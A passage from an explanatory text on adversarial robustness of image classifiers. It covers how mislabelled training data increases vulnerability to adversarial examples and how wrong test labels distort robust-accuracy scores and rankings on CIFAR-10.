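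They suspect the cause is how networks fill in the space around a wrong label. In their example, all the data lie on a line in the plane. One kind of classifier confines each wrong label to a single point of the line. Another gives each wrong label a T-shaped region, which touches the line at one point but spreads out sideways just above it, so every input under the crossbar is vulnerable to a small upward step. On the same training set, the adversarial risk of the pointwise classifier is proportional to the perturbation budget, while every classifier with T-shaped regions has an adversarial risk above a fixed constant.

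The adversarial examples in this illustration lie off the line, where no data occur, so whether they count as errors again depends on an assumed label. Paleka and Sanyal extend the true rule vertically, so a point just above the line gets the same label as the point directly below it. They conjecture that a number of noisy examples polynomial in the dimension and the number of neurons is enough to make networks with one hidden layer vulnerable. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) proves a related result, that the adversarial risk of models that overfit noise can explode even though the true function is robust.

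Random classification noise is nearly as harmful as deliberate poisoning. Paleka and Sanyal compare it with an adversary who inserts the same expected number of mislabelled points wherever they do most damage. With twice the budget and a training set larger by a logarithmic factor, random noise produces at least half as much risk as the adversary does.

Paleka and Sanyal found that human labelling mistakes harm robustness less than uniformly random errors at the same rate. They used a relabelled version of CIFAR-10, in which the majority of three annotators decided each label and about 9% of the labels differed from the originals, and a relabelled CIFAR-100, in which about 40% did. They trained networks to fit the labels completely. Random errors were more harmful on both datasets, and on CIFAR-10 the network trained on human errors was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels.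 They attribute this to people mostly mislabelling unusual images. Few other images lie near these, so few inputs are close enough to be affected by the error. In support, they found that the images people mislabelled had higher memorisation scores than average, which means that a network gets them right only if it has seen them in training.

### Wrong labels in the test set

Suppose 300 of the 10,000 images in a test set have wrong labels, and a classifier agrees with the oracle on every image and throughout the ball of radius b around each one. The classifier's error-region risk on this test set is zero. But the evaluator compares its answers with the recorded labels, finds 300 disagreements before any attack begins, and reports 97% for both ordinary and robust accuracy.

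A classifier can score above 97% only by reproducing some of the 300 wrong labels, and to reach 99% it must reproduce at least 200 of them. It can do this if the training set contains the same kind of mistake, for example if the annotators regularly confused two breeds of dog. If an attacker then alters an image that the classifier had mislabeled in this way, and the classifier switches to the correct label, the evaluator wrongly records a successful attack.

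Wrong test labels can also change which of two classifiers looks more robust. Take two labels and random classification noise at rate η. Let A be the share of inputs on which a classifier gives the right answer throughout the ball, and W the share on which it gives the wrong answer throughout. The true robust accuracy is A, but the expected measured value is

(1 − η)·A + η·W.

Without an attacker, W is 1 − A, and the measured accuracy becomes η + (1 − 2η)·A. This rises with A, so in expectation the noise does not change how classifiers rank by ordinary accuracy. Diochnos gives this as the reason a learner can still look for the rule with the fewest disagreements. With an attacker, A and W can vary separately, and the ranking can change. At a noise rate of 3%, a classifier with A = 60% and W = 5% has an expected score of 58.35%. One with A = 59.8% and W = 20% ranks higher, with an expected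 score of 58.61%, because it is stubbornly wrong more often.

In the CIFAR-10 test set, any image whose recorded label contradicts the most common answer has an uncertainty score, as defined in the previous section, of at least 1. At most about 200 of the 10,000 images, or 2%, can score that high. The figure for the relabelled training set was 9%, so the apparent error rate depends heavily on how many people answer and how carefully they do it.

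Since at most 200 images have wrong labels, correcting them can change a network's robust accuracy by at most two percentage points in either direction. Bartoldson and colleagues' network has a robust accuracy of 73.71%, which would be between about 71.7% and 75.7% if the most common human answer replaced each recorded label. This change is small compared with the network's failure rate of about 26%, but leaderboard entries can differ by less than two points. Evaluators can avoid this error by checking the labels of the original images, and for CIFAR-10 they can use the human answers that Peterson and colleagues collected.
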